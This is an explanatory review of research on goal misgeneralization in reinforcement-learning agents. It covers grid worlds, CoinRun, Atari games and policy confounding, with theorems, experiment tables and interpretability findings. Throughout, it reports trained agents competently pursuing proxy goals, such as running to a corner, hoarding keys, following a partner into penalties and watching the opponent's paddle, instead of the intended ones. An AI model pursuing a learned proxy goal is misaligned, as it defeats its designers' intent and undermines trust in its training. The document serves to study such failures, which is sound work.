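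With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.9, this limit is 0.18 if α is 10% and 0.036 if α is 50%. If α is 1%, the limit is 1.8, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1.

The limit falls to 0 when ε is 0, provided α is above 0. An exactly optimal policy would therefore not fail once every relevant level had some weight in training. If a level makes up a share p of training and the policy loses g in it, the average falls by p × g, so the policy is not exactly optimal. This guarantee covers only levels that appear in training. A few mazes with cheese near the corner do not force even an exactly optimal policy to look for cheese on the far side. Even if a level does appear, ignoring it lowers the average by at most 0.000001 when its weight is one in a million, a loss that real training is unlikely to correct.

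Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training objective, based on worst-case regret, would in principle remove this weakness. A later section covers that result.

### Thresholds in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games to test whether ordinary training fails when distinguishing levels are rare. All three use 13 by 13 grids with randomly placed walls. Two adapt the corner maze and Keys and Chests. The third, Cheese on a Dish, contains a piece of cheese and a dish. Only the cheese earns a reward, but the two are normally in the same square, so reaching the dish is a proxy goal. When they are in different squares, reaching either one ends the episode.

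The researchers trained agents with PPO and a network similar to that of Langosco and colleagues. They drew new levels at random from a fixed distribution throughout training, a standard method called domain randomization. They varied the share α of distinguishing levels between runs, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, so β was close to 1.

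Ordinary training needed a surprisingly large share of distinguishing levels to avoid the failure:

| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share at which ordinary training avoided the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |
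| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |

In the two cheese games, training lasted 200 million steps at 128 steps per level, or about 1.6 million levels. An agent trained with α = 1% therefore met roughly 16,000 distinguishing levels, which was still not enough in Cheese in the Corner. At the lowest non-zero share, an agent would have met only about 16.

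The researchers also checked that the agents were still competent. Agents that did badly on the distinguishing levels still earned high returns on the usual ones. In the two cheese games, they also often reached the proxy goal, the corner or the dish, on the distinguishing levels. Keys and Chests had no equally clear measure of the proxy goal, so the researchers counted the keys the agents carried. Carrying more than three is a sign of hoarding, because the distinguishing levels have only three chests.

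The experiments are consistent with the theorem but do not test it precisely. Nobody measured ε, and the classification of levels was approximate. For example, in Cheese in the Corner, walls blocked the mouse from reaching the cheese in around 7% of the levels from the distinguishing generator. Those levels do not favor either goal, so the effective α was slightly lower than stated. Keys and Chests fits the definitions less well because its usual levels are only approximately non-distinguishing. An agent that gathers keys too early in these levels may open some chests later than it could have.

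### Why the thresholds differ

These results are consistent with the earlier CoinRun experiment, in which placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the failure. That was the smallest non-zero share tested, so an even smaller share might be enough in CoinRun. The measures also differed, since Langosco and colleagues counted failures and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured average return.

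Part of the difference among the three newer games may come from how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal. In Cheese on a Dish, a mouse that reaches the dish first loses the whole reward, because the episode ends. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that reaches the corner can keep moving until the limit of 128 steps and may still come across the cheese. In Keys and Chests, collecting extra keys often only delays the reward. By the logic of the theorem, a mistake that loses more reward should need fewer distinguishing levels to correct, which fits the lower threshold in Cheese on a Dish.

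CoinRun does not fit this pattern. Running right loses fairly little reward, because the agent still hits many displaced coins by accident, yet 2% was enough. One likely reason is that these accidental successes help the agent learn. PPO can strengthen only actions that the agent has tried, and an agent that often bumps into displaced coins is often rewarded for touching them. A mouse heading for a corner probably comes across displaced cheese less often. No experiment has tested this explanation.

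The training settings also differed. The CoinRun agents had a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times that of the grid-world agents, so each update could change the network more. Their entropy bonus, a small incentive to choose actions partly at random, was 0.01, compared with 0.001 in the two cheese games. A larger bonus makes an agent try more things, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Keys and Chests agents also had a bonus of 0.01 and still needed a share of about 10%.

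The evidence is more direct for training length, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied within a single game. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond 200 million steps, as the model predicts if longer training lowers ε. At smaller shares, extra training helped less and less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not fix the misgeneralization. These longer runs used only three random seeds.

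The researchers also varied how prominent the dish was in the agent's input, which consists of several grids, or channels, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, one channel showed the cheese and six identical channels showed the dish. The researchers had added the extra copies because the agent would otherwise have had no reason to favour the dish over the cheese. When they cut the six channels to one, ordinary training became somewhat robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding channels made the failure much more likely. The theorem cannot explain this effect, because the number of channels changes neither the share of distinguishing levels nor the reward the agent loses in them.

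## What decides which goal the agent learns?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a proxy-seeking policy can meet the training standard, but whether training finds one depends largely on inductive bias.

Suppose two image classifiers learn from pictures in which every ball is red and every box is blue. One classifier then labels a picture of a blue ball as a ball because it is round, and the other labels it as a box because it is blue. Both label every training picture correctly, so the training labels cannot explain the difference. If networks of one design usually classify by shape, whatever random weights they start with, that design has an inductive bias towards shape.

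### Simple features and frequent signals

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxy goals that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it relies on simpler features, or on features the network is biased towards. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can run right without recognizing a coin or working out where it is.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, gives a geometric argument for why training would favour simple goals. In a network with only three adjustable numbers, the settings that produce a goal form a plane if the goal requires a particular value for one number, and a line if it requires particular values for two. Training is more likely to end up on the plane than on the line, so it should favour the goal that constrains fewer numbers. The post offers no experiments. One reader replied that the order in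 which a network learns things might matter more. If an agent learns early to run right and already gets nearly every coin, the rewards can teach it little else.

A proxy may also be easier to learn because it comes up more often than the reward, as keys do in Keys and Chests. It may seem odd that frequency matters when the agent earns nothing for picking up a key. The likely explanation lies in how PPO uses the critic's estimates of the expected return. In its simplest form, the signal that tells the actor whether an action went better than expected is

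δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action. If picking up a key raises the estimate from 5 to 6, then with γ = 0.999 the signal is 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 5 = 0.994, almost as if the key itself had paid out a point. In training the higher estimate is right, because another key means another opened chest. Nobody has tested whether this is what caused the hoarding.

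### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which location could not serve as a proxy. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This counts as misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

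The agent's apparent inductive bias towards colour may partly reflect objects missing from the images it received. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to investigate the cause of this preference. They found that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made line objects vanish about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The agent may therefore have had no red line to choose in many of the original trials.

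The researchers built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, pure colours and objects that were always visible. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

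The researchers attribute this to the way computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it through either. To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, and a red line on a black background is invisible. The reverse is true for an agent that relies on the red grid.

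Several results support this account. On black backgrounds, agents offered a red line and a green line split roughly evenly between them. The strength of agents' preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. But colour channels cannot fully explain agents' choices, because the yellow gem also appears in the green grid. An agent that relies on that grid and picks the green line over the gem is presumably also responding to shape.

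In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible in only one grid, and they predicted that no goal misgeneralization would occur. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain the result.

The goal an agent learns therefore depends on the random seed as well as on inductive bias. The red and green grids offer equally simple ways to find a yellow line, and which one an agent uses seems to depend on chance. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A few training runs can easily miss such rare outcomes. If one run in twenty ended differently from the rest, ten runs would still all end the same way about 60% of the time.

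### The actor and the critic

The parts of a single agent can also learn different proxy goals. To find out what the critic had learned in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a map of which pixels most influenced the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

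They then made the end wall permeable, so the character could run through it. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, because the critic had learned to value the wall. If the actor had learned the same proxy goal, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the actor had learned to move right, and it ran through and kept going every time it reached the wall (n = 114).

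This mismatch is possible because the critic affects the actor only during training, through signals such as δ. In the training levels, moving right, going to the wall and going to the coin all require the same moves. Suppose one critic gives the correct value for every possible level, including those with the coin elsewhere, and another assigns value only to reaching the end wall. If their estimates agree on the training levels, they produce the same δ at every step and train the actor in the same way.

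A correct value estimate would therefore not guarantee a correct policy, as Langosco and colleagues also conclude. Their experiment does not show this directly, because its critic was also wrong. If the actor and critic share part of a network, a critic that tracks the coin might help the actor do so too. But training would still not reward the actor more for following the coin than for running right. A correct critic could, however, steer an agent to the coin if the agent chose its moves by comparing the critic's estimates.

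### Inside the maze agent

Behaviour alone cannot show how a network represents a goal. Mini and colleagues looked inside the maze agent in which they had found the 11 cheese-tracking channels, which was trained with cheese in the upper right 5 by 5 squares. With the mouse at the start of a maze, they recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes while choosing an action. They then removed the cheese, recorded the activations again and took the difference, which they called the cheese vector.

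Subtracting the cheese vector while the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese at a fork, but adding the vector did not make it much more likely to do so. The vector most likely carries information about where the cheese is, so adding it would only duplicate information the network already had. After the subtraction, the agent often behaved as it did when there was no cheese in the maze. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

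The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the top right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, both effects appeared. This suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately.

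Parts of the network outside the 11 channels also guide the agent to the cheese. The researchers measured how readily the agent took the direct route to a chosen square, using the average probability of each correct move. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, changing one channel to mark the target gave an average of 0.647, and changing all 11 gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target gave a higher average than changing the channels did.

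These experiments locate information about the cheese, but they do not show how the network weighs the cheese against the corner. The evidence for that comes mostly from behaviour. In a longer account of the work, Mini and colleagues report that the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the fork was further from the corner, after accounting for other distances. They had expected the opposite and could not explain the result. They also concluded that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the corner".

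Other agents of the same design did not all behave alike. The researchers analysed 13 agents whose training regions ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. All 13 were less likely to go for the cheese when it was more steps away or further from the corner, but a greater straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese independently reduced that likelihood in only nine of them.

### Predicting the goal before deployment

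People who know how an agent was trained can sometimes guess roughly what it will do. Before the team published its maze results, one of the researchers, TurnTrout, described the agent's training in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers how it would behave with the cheese in new places. One reader predicted that it would go to the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese. Another also expected it to choose the cheese only within some distance. Both were broadly right, although the first had already talked to the team about its results. Readers also knew that the agent was an example of goal misgeneralization, which a designer would not know in advance.

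*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* makes numerical predictions from an agent's training history. The researchers trained agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested every agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

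In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the 89% result. One likely reason is that the objects were easier to make out. Each maze square was 16 pixels wide in the agent's input, compared with two or three pixels in Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes. The networks and colours also differed, so no single experiment isolates the cause.

The prediction method gives each object a value v, which is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. When an agent has a choice between objects A and B, the predicted probability that it reaches A first is

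P(A) = e^v(A) / (1 + e^v(A) + e^v(B)),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The method simulates training as a gradual increase in the value of the rewarded object. Other objects gain value too, in proportion to how similar they are to the rewarded one. The researchers estimated these similarities from the behaviour of their trained agents.

By one set of estimates, training an agent on a red cross raises the value of a blue cross 63% as much as the value of the red cross, but raises the value of a red ring only 25% as much, so shape dominates. After training on a blue diamond, however, colour matters slightly more than shape: a blue ring gains 48% as much value as the blue diamond, and a red diamond gains 41% as much. Even within this one set of mazes, then, networks don't always prefer shape.

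Earlier training also affects which goal the agent learns. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even when they were absent from the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value that feature more and the new one less. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring would learn less about rings than it would have if the first object had been blue.

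The method predicted behaviour better than simpler versions did, including one that used only the last stage of training. It also worked for agents trained in two stages when fitted only to agents trained in one. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the method may not fully capture the effects of order. The researchers fitted it with data from up to 298 agents, all with the same network design and trained with PPO in the same kind of maze. They trained only one agent per training history, so they could not directly measure the effect of the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone could reverse a preference.

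Designers can avoid the uncertainty about seeds by testing the finished agent. The same 2026 experiments suggest that such tests can also help predict its choices in untested situations. The researchers used three quarters of the data to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This figure measures how consistent an agent's preferences are, not how well its training history predicts them.

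At present, researchers can predict a learned goal from training alone only in small worlds where they have already studied many similar agents. Elsewhere they have to test the agent, and they can distinguish only between the goals they thought to compare. In CoinRun, moving the coin showed that the agent was not seeking the coin. Researchers needed a second test, with a wall the agent could pass through, to show that the actor, the part of the agent that chooses its moves, was not seeking the wall either.

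## Does it happen when nobody plants the correlation?

Researchers deliberately put the correlations into the coin, cheese and key games. Other cases are more natural, to varying degrees. In two of them, researchers designed a game to show the failure but let the correlation arise from the way the agent trained. In another, the failure turned up in an agent that its developers had built for a different purpose. Pong, a commercial Atari game, already contained the correlation before researchers used it for training.

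A natural correlation makes a case more realistic, but it does not show whether the agent learned a wrong goal. An agent may rely on an accidental feature and fail when that feature changes, without pursuing a different goal.

### When a failure counts as a wrong goal

For Shah and colleagues, a system is capable of a goal if a little tuning would get it to achieve the goal, and its behaviour is consistent with the goal if it already does so without any tuning. A system has misgeneralized its goal if, in the new setting:

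- it is capable of the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Their flight-booking example illustrates the capability condition. An assistant chooses flights for a customer, Alice, by scoring each flight with three weights, for its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. But her past choices also fit weights of 1, −5 and 2, which the assistant happens to learn, so it later books expensive night flights. It is capable of choosing as Alice would, because changing the three weights would be enough, but not of looking for the fewest daytime flights, because it has no weight for that feature.

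This definition needs no calculation, unlike the comparison of agents with devices, but it leaves more to judgement because almost any behaviour is consistent with some goal. For example, an agent that never moves is perfect at standing still. The researchers therefore require that, in their own examples, the system scores close to the best possible on a non-trivial task.

### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

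Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster. Picking up a shield earns no points, but if a monster hits an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy focuses on shields while any monsters remain, then on apples.

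Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. The first 25 steps almost always include monsters, so agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely encountered situations where shields are useless. During the tests, agents often destroyed all the monsters. Those trained on 25 steps then kept collecting shields and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps.

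Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem. These agents behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. More training on short episodes would probably not have helped, because every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving.

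This is a mild case of learning the wrong goal. The agent's input shows the whole grid, so it has the information that the monsters are gone. It also collects some apples, so it can evidently do what the designers wanted. Its behaviour is between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only when there are monsters". Like the agent that hoarded keys, it overvalues something that was useful in training.

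This correlation is more natural than one created by a coin that never moves, because it came from the length of the episodes, which a designer might choose for speed or convenience. But Shah and colleagues designed the game to show the failure, so we can't use it to estimate how often short episodes cause problems elsewhere.

### Felling every tree

In Monster Gridworld, the situation changes because the agent destroys the monsters. Tree Gridworld takes this further, because the agent's improving skill changes the world while it is still learning. The agent lives on a 10 by 10 grid with up to ten trees and earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. When n trees are standing and n is less than 10, the probability that a new one appears at the next step is

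r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)).

This gives a probability of about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five and 9% with one. With no trees left, it is one in a million. Chopping the last tree earns a point immediately, but the agent then waits a million steps on average for another. The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce.

The agent learns continuously, without episodes or a test phase. To apply their definition, Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given step as its training. At first it moves at random and rarely chops a tree, so there are usually ten trees. As it gets better at chopping, its reward rises and the number of trees falls. It keeps chopping when only one to three are left, and most of the 256 copies of the world it learns in lose all their trees.

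The agent then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recover. Eventually it rarely chops when six or fewer trees are standing, and the grid usually has between six and nine. The researchers plotted one run in detail and saw the same pattern with other random seeds. When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back, so the agent could not recover.

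Shah and colleagues say that when the agent's reward first peaked, its goal was closer to "chop trees as fast as possible" than to "chop trees sustainably". Until then, getting better at chopping had always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both goals.

Ignorance explains the behaviour about as well as a wrong goal does. An unskilled agent hardly ever sees a grid with few trees, so it has had little chance to learn that trees grow back slowly there. The capability condition is also hard to apply. The agent took a long time to learn restraint, which suggests it was not close to being capable of it, but it may also have learned slowly because a bare grid provides almost no rewards to learn from. Tree Gridworld is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong goal than Monster Gridworld, but better evidence that a distribution shift can occur without anyone changing the environment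 from outside.

### Following a partner that goes wrong

The agent that follows its partner around coloured spheres is a more natural case because nobody built it to demonstrate a failure. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced it as an agent capable of cultural transmission, which means it can learn by watching others. According to *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the aim was for such an agent to pick up knowledge from human players in real time. Ed Hughes, one of its developers, alerted Shah and colleagues to the problem.

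In training, the agent's reward depends only on which spheres it visits, so following its expert partner earns no reward in itself. But the correct order of the spheres is random in each episode and the expert may disappear partway through, so the agent learns to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert has gone.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. They ran 100 random seeds with each type of partner and kept the partner present throughout:

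| Partner | What the partner does | How the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Visits the spheres in the right order | About as well as the expert |
| Random bot | Moves without regard to the right order | Keeps following the partner |
| Anti-expert | Always goes to a wrong sphere next | Far worse than a random policy |

The agent can observe its penalties, so a better agent might follow the anti-expert at first but start exploring for itself after the first penalty. In training, however, the partner was always right, so following it never led to a penalty, and the agent never had to choose between its partner and the evidence of its own rewards.

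This is clear evidence of a wrong goal, because the agent still copies its partner's route competently. It is less certain whether the agent could quickly learn to find the right order despite a misleading partner. The expert was not always there, so the agent must have had some practice without a partner, but that is an inference, not a test of the capability condition.

The correlation came from a deliberate choice by the developers, who included an expert that was always right because they wanted the agent to imitate it. They also trained the agent to predict its partner's relative position, to encourage it to pay attention to the partner. This training signal did not reward following, so the reward was still correct, but it probably made the partner a more prominent feature. Nobody intended the agent to keep following a partner that led it into penalties.

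### Watching the wrong paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple tennis game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A player wins a point when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21, so the reward matches the aim of the game. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the position of that paddle.

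*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) shows that agents can learn to rely on a correlation that nobody planted. Its agents choose actions based on a list of objects and the relations between them, and each policy was converted into a decision tree that a person can read. The tree for Pong based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Over 100,000 frames played by a random agent, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The paddle's position may even be more reliable than the ball's, because the ball flickers on the screen.

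The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. In the normal game, their readable agents had averaged 17.2 and ordinary agents trained on pixels had averaged 16.4. With the opponent hidden, both types did about as badly as random play, which averages −20.7. Maps of which pixels mattered most to the ordinary agents had not revealed the problem, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles. A readable agent trained without the opponent in its list of usable objects learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

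*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested the problem before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. One of its hand-coded opponents always tracked the ball, while another did so only when the ball was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Agents trained against the constant tracker did better, which suggested that they were using its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position and might generalize poorly. The later tests with a hidden opponent provide more direct evidence.

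Pong has other regularities that an agent can exploit. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. While lining up a shot, the agent paid attention to little besides its own paddle, apparently because the movements of the ball and opponent were fully predictable. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes an agent that perfected a shot the built-in opponent could not return. This shot serves the intended goal of winning points as long as the opponent stays the same.

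### Scores on simplified Atari games

Hiding the opponent removes the clue. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, also tested a version of Pong in which the clue is still visible but wrong. After returning the ball, the opponent stands still until the agent has hit it back. This should make the game no harder for a player who watches the ball.

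The Pong test belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games, most of them meant to make the game easier. The researchers trained or obtained agents for the original games and tested them on the variations without further training. The table gives scores before and after some of these changes for PPO, DQN and IMPALA. DQN estimates the value of each action, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method designed to collect experience on many machines at once.

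| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All the cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout | The player's paddle and the ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
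| Boxing | The player's character turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo | The monkeys and coconuts are gone | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Pong, reliance on the opponent's paddle is common but not inevitable. Three further algorithms also went from winning to losing heavily, but IMPALA's small drop was within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that several features of IMPALA, such as smoother policy updates, might explain this, but these are guesses.

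It is harder to say whether the Pong agents have a wrong goal. With the opponent hidden, they play as badly as random, which looks like a capability failure. With the opponent standing still, an agent could be competently lining up its paddle with the motionless one, which would count as pursuing a wrong goal. We can't tell from a score of −15 whether it is doing this. Measuring the distance between the two paddles during these games would help.

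Even if the agent's paddle matched the opponent's perfectly, the agent's goal could be either to stay level with the opponent or to hit the ball, using the opponent's paddle as evidence of where the ball is. Both goals produce the same movements, so the difference does not matter under a definition based only on behaviour. A designer, though, would probably say the second agent has the right goal and a bad way of finding the ball. Pong is the most natural example of a spurious correlation here, but it shows a brittle policy more clearly than a wrong goal.

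### Brittle policies in the other games

Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops across the collection as evidence that agents learn misaligned policies. To check that the changes had not made the games harder, they recruited about 130 people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. People's scores rose clearly in 13 of 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and more noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Everyone played the changed version last, so practice may account for some of the human improvement, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between people and IMPALA.

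The comparison shows that the agents depend on details that people can ignore, but not that they pursue other goals. In Breakout and Boxing, only colours changed, and the agents most likely no longer recognize the objects. In Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a road, a DQN agent that scores 0 never gets across, even though the cars have stopped. The drops in Space Invaders follow a three-pixel shift that a person might not notice. Without evidence that the agents perform some other task well, these are all capability failures.

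The researchers also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance, so poor vision does not fully explain the failures. The most robust of these agents, which use decision trees like those in the Pong study, lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

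Kangaroo does not belong with the other cases because its reward function is flawed. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing up to the joey. An agent that stays at the bottom and punches monkeys is doing what the reward function favours, and it loses its main source of points when the monkeys disappear.

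The Atari results also cannot show how common any of these failures are. For the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents had already done worse. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. They propose varying features that stay fixed in training and estimating what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. HackAtari provides many features to vary, but such an estimate would require choosing them without regard to the results and checking what the agents do as well as how many points they lose.

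## Can the agent's own behaviour create the correlation?

The correlations in the examples so far came from the layout of the levels, the length of the episodes or the behaviour of another player, but an agent can also create one itself. As training goes on, the agent settles into a routine and sees only a small part of what its environment allows. Within that routine, two features may always occur together even though nothing else in the environment connects them. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. Researchers created the correlation in CoinRun by fixing the coin's position, but policy confounding can occur without a designer planting anything.

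### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze with a green exit and a purple exit. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it has to leave by the exit of the same colour. It gains 1 point for the right exit and loses 1 point for the wrong one. It also loses 0.1 points per step, which encourages it to take a short route. The agent can always observe its location, but it sees the signal only in the starting cell. Its network receives recent observations along with the current one, so the agent can remember the signal.

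Early in training, the agent wanders and may be anywhere in the maze after either signal, so it needs to remember the colour. Later it settles into taking the top route after green and the bottom route after purple. It can then tell the colour from its location, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

For the test, the researchers add ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one route to the other. If the agent sees a green signal but slides to the bottom route, it continues to the purple exit, because its routine has only taken it along the bottom route after a purple signal.

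The reward function is correct, and the agent could have reached all the same positions in the original maze. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization: the agent fails on unfamiliar routes through a familiar environment. They compare it to an office robot that takes a corridor to fetch coffee and goes to the printer room to fetch copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and comes back with copies instead.

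Unlike Tree Gridworld, the T-Maze stays the same during training, but the agent visits a shrinking part of it. The agent's policy determines how often it is on the bottom route after a green signal, and this happens less often as the agent improves. In the model by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, by contrast, the designer fixes the share of distinguishing levels.

The maze has several equally short routes, and the problem depends on which ones the agent settles on. If its two routes shared a cell, the agent would still have to remember the signal when it reached that cell.

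### Prediction and intervention

Suau and colleagues describe a state as a list of variables. In the T-Maze, these are the agent's past and present locations, its past actions and the signal it saw. A state representation, written Φ(s), keeps some of these variables and drops the others. The representation is sufficient if the variables it keeps predict the reward and what happens next in every state. In the T-Maze, the signal and the current location are enough, and the agent needs both.

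A representation can also be sufficient only in the states a particular policy visits. Under the routine described above, the current location alone is enough after the first step.

A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s, next state s′ and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a), or

P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

The first line concerns the reward, and the second concerns the probability of what comes next. The left side of each line is the prediction from the retained variables while the agent follows π. The right side is the prediction when someone sets those variables by intervention, taking into account every state that shares their values, including any that π never visits. The do-operator, written do(·), comes from causal inference, where it distinguishes the effect of changing something from the evidence gained by observing it. For example,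 a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one.

Suppose Φ keeps only the agent's location. Under the agent's routine, the reward at the green exit is always +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If someone puts the agent at the green exit regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 after green and −1 after purple. Location no longer determines the reward, so the policy confounds this representation. The ice acts much like this intervention, because it changes the agent's location without changing the signal.

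The paper's Theorem 1 connects this definition to the variables an agent can do without. Let Φ* be a minimal representation, meaning that it is sufficient in every state and that removing any variable would make it insufficient. If a representation with only some of these variables is sufficient in the states that π visits, then π confounds that smaller representation.

The proof is by contradiction. If π did not confound the smaller representation, that representation's predictions would still hold under intervention. They would then be right in every state, including those that π never visits. The smaller representation would therefore be sufficient everywhere, which contradicts Φ* being minimal.

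The theorem does not show that a network will learn the smaller representation, or that an agent using it will always choose badly in an unfamiliar state. Suau and colleagues explain that a network can learn this representation because, once the agent has settled on a policy, most of its training data come from the same few routes, and the network may forget that a variable mattered under earlier policies. A method that stores a separate value for every state avoids this because it does not group states together.

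### PPO and DQN in three small worlds

Suau and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in 2024, with experiments in the T-Maze and two other grid worlds. In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. In Diversion, it has to cross a two-row grid, and it usually takes the top row.

| World | What the agent needs to know | What is enough under its routine | Change in the test |
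|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Its location and the signal it saw | Its location | Ice moves it to the other route |
| Key2Door | Its location and whether it has the key | Its location | It starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Its row and column | Its column | A diversion sign forces it into the bottom row |

The first two worlds require memory. In this version of Key2Door, the agent does not observe whether it has the key and must infer this from where it has been. In Diversion, the agent can always see its row and column, so policy confounding does not depend on hidden information.

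The researchers compared PPO with DQN, using 10 random seeds for each. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from what its current policy does. DQN is off-policy and can reuse past steps, which it stores in a replay buffer that discards the oldest steps when full.

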